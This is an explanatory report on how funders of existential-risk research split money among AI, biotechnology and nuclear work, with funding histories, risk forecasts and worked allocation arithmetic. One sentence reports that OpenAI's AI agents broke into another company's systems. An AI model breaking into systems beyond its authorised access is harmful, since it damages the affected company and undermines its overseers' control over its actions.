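# Funding existential-risk research: how small funders choose between AI, biotechnology and nuclear topics

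## Who pays for existential-risk research, and how much do they give?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, for example from an engineered virus, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers study such risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and other sources. Governments pay for some of this work, and AI companies employ safety researchers, but independent research groups depend largely on donations. One large philanthropic organisation and several small ones supply much of that money.

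Global catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk because it covers any risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would count, even if civilisation recovered within a generation. Many grants address both kinds of risk, since work that makes an extinction-level pandemic less likely also helps against a less severe one.

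Funders in this field use a few terms constantly:

- A grant is money given for a stated purpose without repayment, such as $100,000 for a university laboratory to test respirators.
- In a request for proposals (RFP), a funder publicly names a subject and pays selected applicants before they do the work. A foundation might invite plans for detecting new pathogens in sewage and pay for the best five.
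- A contest pays for finished work that judges rank best, or for meeting a stated target. An example is $50,000 for the best essay on how a nuclear war would affect food supplies.
- Regranting means giving a budget to chosen individuals who then make grants at their own discretion. A donor might give ten researchers $100,000 each to spend on projects they know.
- The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or prize. If a second donor stood ready to pay for the respirator tests, the first donor's $100,000 achieved less than it seemed to.

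### The large funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more than anyone else in the field. Its staff choose grants mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of that. The organisation has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026).

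Much of that money went to causes unrelated to existential risk. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts the year's grants for people's health and welfare and for farm animals at over $400 million, which leaves roughly $600 million for everything else. Technical AI safety, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their builders intend, received $157 million in more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, attributes part of that rise to a request for proposals. He warns in the letter that AI giving may not grow dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers' time is scarce and some of it will go into starting new organisations.

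Growth in the overall budget is therefore a poor guide to growth in funding for existential-risk research. At the end of November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to global health over three years, including earlier commitments. Part of the reasoning is that more donors will soon arrive, so a dollar buys more now than it will then. A funder of AI or pandemic research could reason the same way, but the commitment covers only malaria and other global health work.

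### The small funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the small funder with the fullest public record. The money in its recent rounds belongs to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In 2025 twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, proposed amounts for each applicant, and Tallinn made the final adjustments. The yearly totals below are sums of the rounds listed in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure comes from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and the 2026 estimate comes from its call for applications.

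| Year | Total ($ million) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | One round, in the last quarter |
| 2020 | 5.4 | Two rounds |
| 2021 | 19.4 | Two rounds |
| 2022 | 18.1 | Two rounds |
| 2023 | 42.3 | Includes 9.6 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked SFF to count |
| 2024 | 24.0 | Includes 4.1 for research on hardware safeguards in AI chips |
| 2025 | 34.9 | Includes about 9.7 in conditional matching pledges |
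| 2026 | 20–40 | Estimate made before the round |

The total grew about seventeenfold over six years, but it more than doubled in 2023 and then fell by over 40 per cent. An organisation that hired staff on the basis of the 2023 round would have faced a much smaller pool a year later. SFF's own estimates were also hard for applicants to budget around, because it gave more than the top of its announced range in eight of the twelve rounds from 2019 to 2025.

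The 2025 figure includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, which are promises to add to other people's donations at a set rate, up to a limit. This money is paid only if the recipients find other donors. Without it, the 2025 total is about $25 million, close to that of 2024. The 2026 estimate includes $6–12 million for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which leaves $14–28 million for the main round. The series probably omits some grants that SFF began making in 2024 through a committee that requires no applications, which would make its totals too low.

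Even in a good year, SFF gives much less than Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for technical AI safety alone came to about four and a half times SFF's total for all subjects.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on AI policy, got most of its money from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth roughly $665 million on paper. The gift is a reserve to be spent over many years, so its size is a poor guide to how much FLI grants in a given year. FLI's staff design its programmes and bring in outside reviewers to assess applications.

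The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations from many individuals, and a small group of mostly part-time fund managers decides where the money goes. Its grants have typically totaled millions of dollars a year. Many go to individual researchers, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can support only if an established charity agrees to receive the money for them.

Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy both advise donors and make grants. Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge promise to donate a share of what they earn when they sell their companies. Its research staff recommend charities to them and run a pooled fund for global catastrophic risks. Longview advises wealthy donors and also runs pooled funds, including one for nuclear weapons policy. Staff at both organisations decide how to spend the pooled money, while donors make the final decision on the rest. The total "money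 moved" by either organisation is therefore larger than the budget its staff control.

Three other funders are often mentioned. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit founded in 1986, raises money from other donors and gives some of it out as small grants for AI safety and related science. The Astralis Foundation focuses on AI safety and governance. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, makes both grants and investments, and is mainly concerned that AI could lead to suffering on a very large scale.

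These funders also give to one another, so adding up their published totals counts some dollars twice. For example, SFF recommended $175,000 for the Foresight Institute in its 2025 round.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field lost a major funder, the FTX Future Fund, within days in November 2022. The fund had opened that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its small staff hoped to give away at least $100 million in the first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. They made grants through an open call for applications, through regranting and by choosing recipients themselves. By September they had committed around $160 million, nearly nine times what SFF distributed in all of 2022.

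In early November, customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX did not have. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Groups that had hired staff against promised grants had to find the money elsewhere or let people go. Groups that had already received their grants risked losing them, because the managers of the bankruptcy could try to recover the money for FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the field, paid back almost $27 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest remaining source, paused most new commitments in this area for some months while it worked out how far to raise its standards. SFF's total rose by $24 million in 2023,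 a fraction of what the Future Fund had been committing.

The director of one animal-welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists, who provide much of this money, have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders helps if only one of them fails, but it helps less if they all hold the same kind of asset, as many did by late 2026.

### What AI wealth changed in 2026

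Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Several of its early employees and investors have ties to effective altruism, and the company, its founders and its staff have promised shares to charity. The sums are far larger than any the field has handled, but most are promises or forecasts.

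Anthropic has given little money so far, and hardly any of it towards existential risk. It has promised $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco through 2027, of which the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar causes. It has committed another $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship programme. Its payment closest to existential-risk research is $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, but that is political spending.

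Anthropic has set aside 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company, in a new Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price on 23 November they were worth about $74 billion. The board may add a further 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and has no timetable for paying anything out. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, and its worked example is job losses. The plans do not reserve a share for research on catastrophic risk.

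The next group of donors is Anthropic's employees, about half of whom have pledged shares. The company matches gifts three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their stock until spring 2027. Many of the gifts will then pass through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no minimum yearly payout.

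Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the public offering price a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and they may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their stock.

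The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become another very large funder. It holds about a quarter of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The foundation said then that it would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning protection against harms from AI, but it set no date for spending the full sum. Only the AI resilience work overlaps with existential risk.

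Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year, which depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Both figures cover every cause, from malaria nets to children's savings accounts. If 1 per cent of Berger's $40 billion went to existential risk, that would be $400 million a year, more than eleven times SFF's total for 2025.

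### What a fall in AI shares would do

All of these sums move with share prices. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. TechCrunch had valued the company's fund, the employee pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion in total, but at that close they were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than Coefficient Giving has reported giving since 2014.

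The older donors are also financially exposed to AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. Coefficient Giving has AI holdings of its own and has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI. This is an informed guess, since neither man's full holdings are public.

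Chen asked people who work in the area how likely a crash is, defined as a fall of about 80 per cent in the leading AI companies' value or revenue within two years. One answered "not that low" and added that Claude had estimated 10 per cent. These are the opinions of a handful of people. A fall of that size from the price on 23 November would cut Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund from $74 billion to about $15 billion and the founders' pledge to about $24 billion, which would still be very large sums by the field's standards. The greater danger is to groups that expand because they expect gifts that donors have not yet made and could still withdraw.

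A donor whose giving rises with Anthropic's share price also has a conflict of interest, because the donor has a financial reason to prefer research that does not lower that price, even if the donor never acts on that reason. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to examine how its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

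One of Chen's respondents suggested that funding may be worth much less after an AI crash, because progress would be slower and the danger less pressing. This is plausible for research on AI risk, though a price war or a lawsuit could also lower share prices while the technology advanced as before. The argument fails for pandemics and nuclear war. Groups that work on these risks draw on many of the same donors, so a collapse in AI shares would cut their income without making either risk any less likely.

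## How can a funder compare AI, biotechnology and nuclear risk?

A small funder with applications from AI, biotechnology and nuclear groups needs a common measure of what its money would achieve in each field. Many funders judge a problem by its importance (how much harm it threatens), its tractability (how much of it extra work would solve) and its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Holden Karnofsky developed this method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, turned it into a formula in late 2014.

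### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

In the formula, each factor has a unit:

- Importance is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1 per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources.

When a funder multiplies the three, the middle units cancel:

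(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a problem would save 1,000 lives, and that a 1 per cent increase in spending would solve 0.1 per cent of it. If the world now spends $100 million a year on the problem, an extra $1 million is a 1 per cent increase and would save 100 lives. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would save ten.

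The careers charity 80,000 Hours measures tractability by asking what share of a problem would be solved if the resources spent on it doubled. This might be 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, and 1 per cent where it is slow. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference. The scale can represent very large gaps, such as the one between global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, which receives under $100 million. 80,000 Hours also warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. A funder who counts only charitable grants as spending on pandemics will find the subject far more neglected than one who also counts government biodefence budgets.

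Neglectedness needs its own factor only if returns diminish. If every dollar solved the same share of a problem until it was fully solved, it wouldn't matter how much others had already spent. Pablo (2022), in an edit to the Forum's entry on the method, reports that the philosophers Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed using just two factors when returns are constant. They think three factors suit problems where returns diminish, especially where they diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit.

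Cotton-Barratt argues that research on problems of unknown difficulty should often have roughly logarithmic returns. A problem might yield to $1 million of work, or it might need $10 million or $100 million. If a funder thinks these equally likely, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of success. With benefits B and resources R, this gives

B = w × ln(R) + constant

and the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve:

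dB/dR = w ÷ R

The marginal value of funding an area is w/R, where the weight w combines importance with tractability and R is current spending. Dividing by R accounts for neglectedness. If one area already receives ten times as much money as another, it is the better use of the next dollar only if its weight is more than ten times as large.

### Estimates of the risks

A funder can start by weighting each risk by its estimated chance of causing a disaster. The best-known estimates appear in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures cover permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction.

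In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord explains that he rated the risk from nuclear war so low partly because scientists know of no way that an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to extinction. He judged there that nuclear risk had risen since his book *The Precipice*, while some changes had raised AI and pandemic risk and others had lowered them. He kept his original estimates because he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed by that much.

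A larger set of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting competition that ran from June to October 2022. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants forecast individually, then joined teams that shared arguments and wrote up their reasons. They also won prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

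Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward its accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the organisers paid participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with them. The organisers defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. They feared that open discussion of deadly pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about the worst biological outcomes only in separate surveys, without written reasons.

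The table shows the tournament's median forecasts beside Ord's figures. The experts in each column specialize in that subject: about 30 for AI, seven for pathogens and 13 for nuclear weapons.

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice*: existential catastrophe within about 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Experts: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
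| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Experts: catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe from all causes combined at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

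The ranking of the three areas depends on whether a funder is more concerned with extinction or catastrophe. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found from the teams' written arguments that many expected a nuclear war to hit mostly the Northern Hemisphere and spare remote islands. Forecasters disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, in which soot from a nuclear war blocks sunlight and cools the climate. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Many participants also questioned why a government would want a biological weapon that it could not aim.

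These medians come from small and unusual groups. The table uses the survey taken after the tournament, which only seven biorisk experts answered, compared with fourteen for the survey before it. About 42 per cent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the expert group may have contained more people who were already worried. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

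### How the AI forecasts have aged

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the AI results had come in well above expectations. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

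Language models also did better than expected on three standard tests, which covered competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results on these tests and the Olympiad a probability of 9.7 per cent, and AI experts 24.6 per cent. The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

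The misses suggest that many participants expected advanced AI too late, and their estimates of the danger depended on its timing. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) A funder who starts from the tournament's numbers and now thinks such AI likely by 2070 has reason to multiply the AI figures by three or four.

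The record is much less useful for deciding whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters about extinction. AI experts were more accurate about AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-run risk.

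### Dividing $5 million: an invented example

In this example, which uses invented round figures, a funder has $5 million and assigns weights of 100 to AI, 33 to biotechnology and 1 to nuclear risk. These weights are proportional to Ord's probabilities, so using them means assuming that a given percentage increase in spending would cut each risk by the same percentage. Current spending is $400 million on AI, $150 million on biotechnology and $40 million on nuclear risk.

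| Area | Weight | Current spending ($ million) | Marginal value | Marginal value after another $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.247 |
| Biotechnology | 33 | 150 | 0.22 | 0.213 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

The funder should give the whole $5 million to AI, because AI would still have the highest marginal value after receiving it. AI's marginal value would fall to that of biotechnology only after AI had received about $55 million of new money. Nuclear work would receive funding only after AI and biotechnology had together received roughly $4.8 billion.

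Now suppose the funder also cares about disasters from which humanity would recover, and so raises the nuclear weight to 30. The marginal value of nuclear work becomes 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, three times that of AI work. It is still 0.67 after nuclear work has received the full $5 million, so changing this one weight moves the entire budget from another area to nuclear work.

Splitting money between AI and nuclear work would be best only if the nuclear weight were between about 9.9 and 11.25. Below that range, all the money should go to AI, and above it, all should go to nuclear work. Diminishing returns can explain why a funder with $500 million spreads its money, but not why a funder with $5 million does, because only the larger sum changes the marginal values much.

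The tournament's forecasts can replace the invented weights. At these spending levels, the next dollar should go to AI rather than nuclear work only if AI's weight is more than ten times as large. Ord's ratio of AI to nuclear risk is 100 to 1, but the tournament's forecasts of extinction imply about 5.5 to 1 for the experts and 5 to 1 for the superforecasters. Under either of the tournament's ratios, the $5 million should go to nuclear work if the two problems are equally tractable. Counting catastrophes as well as extinction would strengthen the case for nuclear work.

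Assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2070 reverses this result. AI's lead over nuclear weapons grows to about 11 to 1 for the experts and 13.5 to 1 for the superforecasters, just enough to favour funding AI work again. But the experts' result depends on how advanced AI is defined. When the organisers defined it by a sudden jump in world output, the experts' median estimate was 3 per cent, which favours nuclear work instead.

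The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Another question was how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, and after the tournament the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less than nuclear risk overall but was underfunded at the margin. The formula allows for this pattern, because the best division when nothing has been spent is in proportion to the weights, while an extra dollar should go wherever weight divided by spending is highest.

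### Why a small funder might still split its money

Being unsure about the weights is not in itself a reason to split the money, because a funder that averages them still backs one area. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only existential catastrophes matter, which would give nuclear risk a weight of 1, and a 40 per cent chance that recoverable disasters count too, which would give it a weight of 30. AI has a weight of 100 in both cases. The average nuclear weight is 12.6, which gives nuclear work a marginal value of 0.315, and the whole $5 million goes to it.

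To split its budget, the funder needs a different rule, such as worldview diversification, which Karnofsky set out for Open Philanthropy in 2016. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and the funder reserves a substantial share of its budget for each worldview it finds plausible. In the example, it might give $3 million to AI and $2 million to nuclear work. By the averaged weights, it would lose about 8 per cent of the possible benefit, but it would avoid basing its whole budget on a moral judgement it holds with only modest confidence.

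Karnofsky argued that a very large funder shouldn't follow only one worldview, partly because it would run into diminishing returns. He also argued that funders learn about a field by working in it, which gives them better options if their views change. Neither argument applies fully to a small budget. Five million dollars barely affects returns, and a small funder can often learn from other funders' grants. Small funders also give alongside donors with other worldviews, so the field may remain diverse even if each small funder backs a single area. Karnofsky's argument about fairness between moral views still applies. Some donors find it persuasive, and others see it as a reluctance to follow their own estimates.

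Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, built a cross-cause model that compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk by healthy years of life gained per $1,000. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges. In some draws, a project fails or makes matters worse. For existential risk, most draws show no benefit and a few show an enormous one. When users allow for a long future, the average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and settles only after billions of draws.

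The model's results for existential risk depend mostly on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads into space. These matter little when choosing between preventing extinction by AI and preventing extinction by a virus, because the same future would be lost. But they greatly affect the weight given to nuclear risk. A war from which humanity recovers counts for little beside extinction if humanity could last for millions of years, but for much more if the funder looks only a thousand years ahead, as the model does by default.

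The same group has since released tools that build a portfolio. In one, donors choose their attitude to risk and how fast returns diminish, and the tool divides a budget among broad causes. In another, they assign seats in an imaginary parliament to different moral views and choose a rule for reaching decisions. Some rules give everything to the option with the highest average score, while others let each view's representatives bargain for a share. The donor's choice of rule therefore partly determines whether the money is divided.

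A funder may also spread its grants to improve the chance that at least one succeeds. This makes sense if the funder cares about its own record, but it has less to gain if it cares only about the total risk to the world, since $5 million is under 1 per cent of the $590 million already in use in the example.

Differences between projects are a better reason to split funding between topics. The marginal values in the example describe average projects, but a funder doesn't have to choose an average project. Suppose the best unfunded nuclear project does 15 times as much good per dollar as the nuclear average. Its marginal value would be 0.375, above the AI average of 0.25, even with a nuclear weight of 1. The best AI project may also be much better than the AI average, so the funder has to compare actual proposals.

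Good projects are often small as well. A team of three might need $400,000 and have little use for $800,000, so returns can fall steeply within a single project even when they hardly fall across the whole area. Once the funder has paid for the best AI proposal in full, the next best use of money may be a biotechnology proposal. A funder who spends $5 million on a dozen projects this way could easily end up supporting all three areas, in proportions that vary from year to year with the proposals on offer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators estimate how the value of additional money falls within each project, for much the same reason.

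Specialist knowledge helps a funder recognise good proposals. A former arms-control negotiator can probably judge a plan to prevent false missile warnings better than a plan to inspect the inner workings of a neural network. If expertise doubles the good done by the projects a funder picks, it more than makes up for biotechnology's small disadvantage in the example, but not for the tenfold gap between AI and nuclear work. Funders also tend to concentrate their money in the area they know, so expertise explains differences between funders better than it explains why any one funder splits its budget. The exception is a fund whose evaluators come from several fields.

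The areas also overlap. Ord warns that language models could help people with less training make and release dangerous pathogens. Few people would want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people are able to cause one, the more likely it is that one of them would want to. Participants in the tournament listed biological and nuclear weapons among the ways an AI system might kill most of humanity.

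This overlap can change where the money should go. If a tenth of the AI weight in the example comes from engineered pandemics that better biological defences could prevent, defence work is credited with an extra 10 points. That raises biotechnology's weight from 33 to 43 and its marginal value from 0.22 to 0.29, which is above AI's 0.25, so the whole $5 million moves to biotechnology. Ord is enthusiastic about genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens in waste water, and about filters or ultraviolet light that clean indoor air. Both would help whether or not AI had a part in the attack.

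Overlap between risks is a reason to fund projects that reduce several at once, but not in itself a reason to split money between fields. A funder who keeps separate budgets for AI and biotechnology may miss projects that address both, because each team regards them as the other's responsibility.

### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

A critic could accept this arithmetic but reject its inputs. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments, and the same complaint applies to a funder's weights. Past data are of little help. As titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths from today's AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people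 fear.

Informed people disagree widely about the size of these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 150 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent. Estimates also depend on the answer format. In a survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested them in the same way when the tournament's results came out.

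Ranking adds a further bias. A funder that picks the highest of several rough estimates tends to pick one that is too high, because overestimates are more likely to rank first. The vaguest estimates have the most room for error, and the AI estimates are among the vaguest.

Ezra Karger, who led the study of the tournament, replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who make decisions about complex subjects already rely on forecasts, whether or not they write them down. Funders do the same when they make grants. In the example, a funder that gives its whole $5 million to nuclear work, and believes this does the most good, is implicitly giving nuclear risk a weight of at least 11.25, compared with 100 for AI. If the funder states that number, a colleague can dispute it. Karger does not claim that forecasts alone should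 settle such questions, and a bad estimate is no more accurate because funders already rely on estimates.

Some of the errors also cancel, because multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves the division of the $5 million unchanged. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Experts thought extinction from AI was eight times as likely as superforecasters did, yet the two groups nearly agreed on how AI compared with nuclear weapons. They disagreed far more on how AI compared with engineered pathogens. Experts thought AI was three times as likely to cause extinction, while superforecasters thought it was 38 times as likely.

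A funder can therefore test how large an error in the estimates would change its decision. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether even that margin is wide enough. In the example, dividing AI's weight by three and multiplying biotechnology's by three puts biotechnology far ahead, so Ord's figures cannot settle which of the two ranks higher. Doing the same with AI and nuclear risk leaves AI narrowly ahead, at 0.083 to 0.075. The tournament's figures put nuclear risk ahead of AI because their ratio of AI to nuclear risk differs from Ord's by much more than his margin allows.

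Some wrong choices also matter more than others. If the weights in the example are right, giving the $5 million to biotechnology instead of AI still achieves 87 per cent of the possible benefit, whereas giving it to nuclear work achieves about 9 per cent. A funder torn between AI and biotechnology would therefore do better to compare individual proposals than to refine the probabilities. A funder considering nuclear work has more reason to examine the weight assigned to it, especially how bad a nuclear winter would be and how much a recoverable disaster should count.

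## Why does AI get most of the money and nuclear risk so little?

Funders of existential-risk research give far more to AI than to biotechnology, and very little to nuclear risk. The gap is wider than many of the risk estimates in the previous section can justify. It also depends on who the donors are, which groups ask them for money and how much governments already spend.

### How the money divides

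The best record of a small funder's choices comes from SFF's 2025 round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by what their websites show them doing in the previous two years. Because some groups work on several subjects, it gives a minimum and a maximum for each area. The minimum counts only groups that clearly specialise in the area, while the maximum counts every group that does some work in it. The best guess is the average of the two.

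| Area | Best guess ($ million) | Range ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.4 | 28.2–30.6 | 86% |
| Biotechnology | 2.6 | 2.3–2.9 | 7.5% |
| Other catastrophic risks, including nuclear | 0.16 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.5% |
| Everything else, such as longevity and forecasting | 2.1 | 1.3–2.9 | 6% |

Moving a few groups between categories would change the shares little, but biotechnology's share depends on a single charity, SecureBio. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $754,000 for SecureBio's own research and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio receives the money for both. Without those two grants, biotechnology would have had about 1 per cent of the round's funding.

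No recipient works mainly on nuclear weapons. The closest is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption blocked sunlight. It got $40,000, about 0.1 per cent of the total.

The Long-Term Future Fund is harder to classify because it has not published a payout report in a long time, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a list of funders with rough estimates of their giving. The bulletin puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $3 million a year, down from a higher level in the past. The Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks can support all three areas, but its remit doesn't show how it divides its money among them.

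Coefficient Giving's figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) show a similar preference on a much larger scale.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training of new researchers | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 (expected) |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 (part of the year) |

AI giving grew dramatically in 2026, though Berger had warned that it might not. Biosecurity giving grew almost as fast, and its share of the two budgets combined stayed near 15 per cent. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for biosecurity, which closed in May, forecast more than $100 million for the year, and the team comfortably passed that figure.

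All private donors together gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022). Coefficient Giving committed about seven and a half times that amount, $352 million, to AI in August 2026 alone. Toma's figure is several years old, but nuclear giving would need to have grown more than twentyfold since then to match Coefficient Giving's 2026 AI budget.

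### The Future of Life Institute's changing subjects

FLI has funded both AI and nuclear research, so its history shows how a small funder chooses when it is free to change subject. In its first programme, in 2015, it made 34 grants for AI safety with backing from Elon Musk. In a second AI programme, in 2018, it made ten grants for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do.

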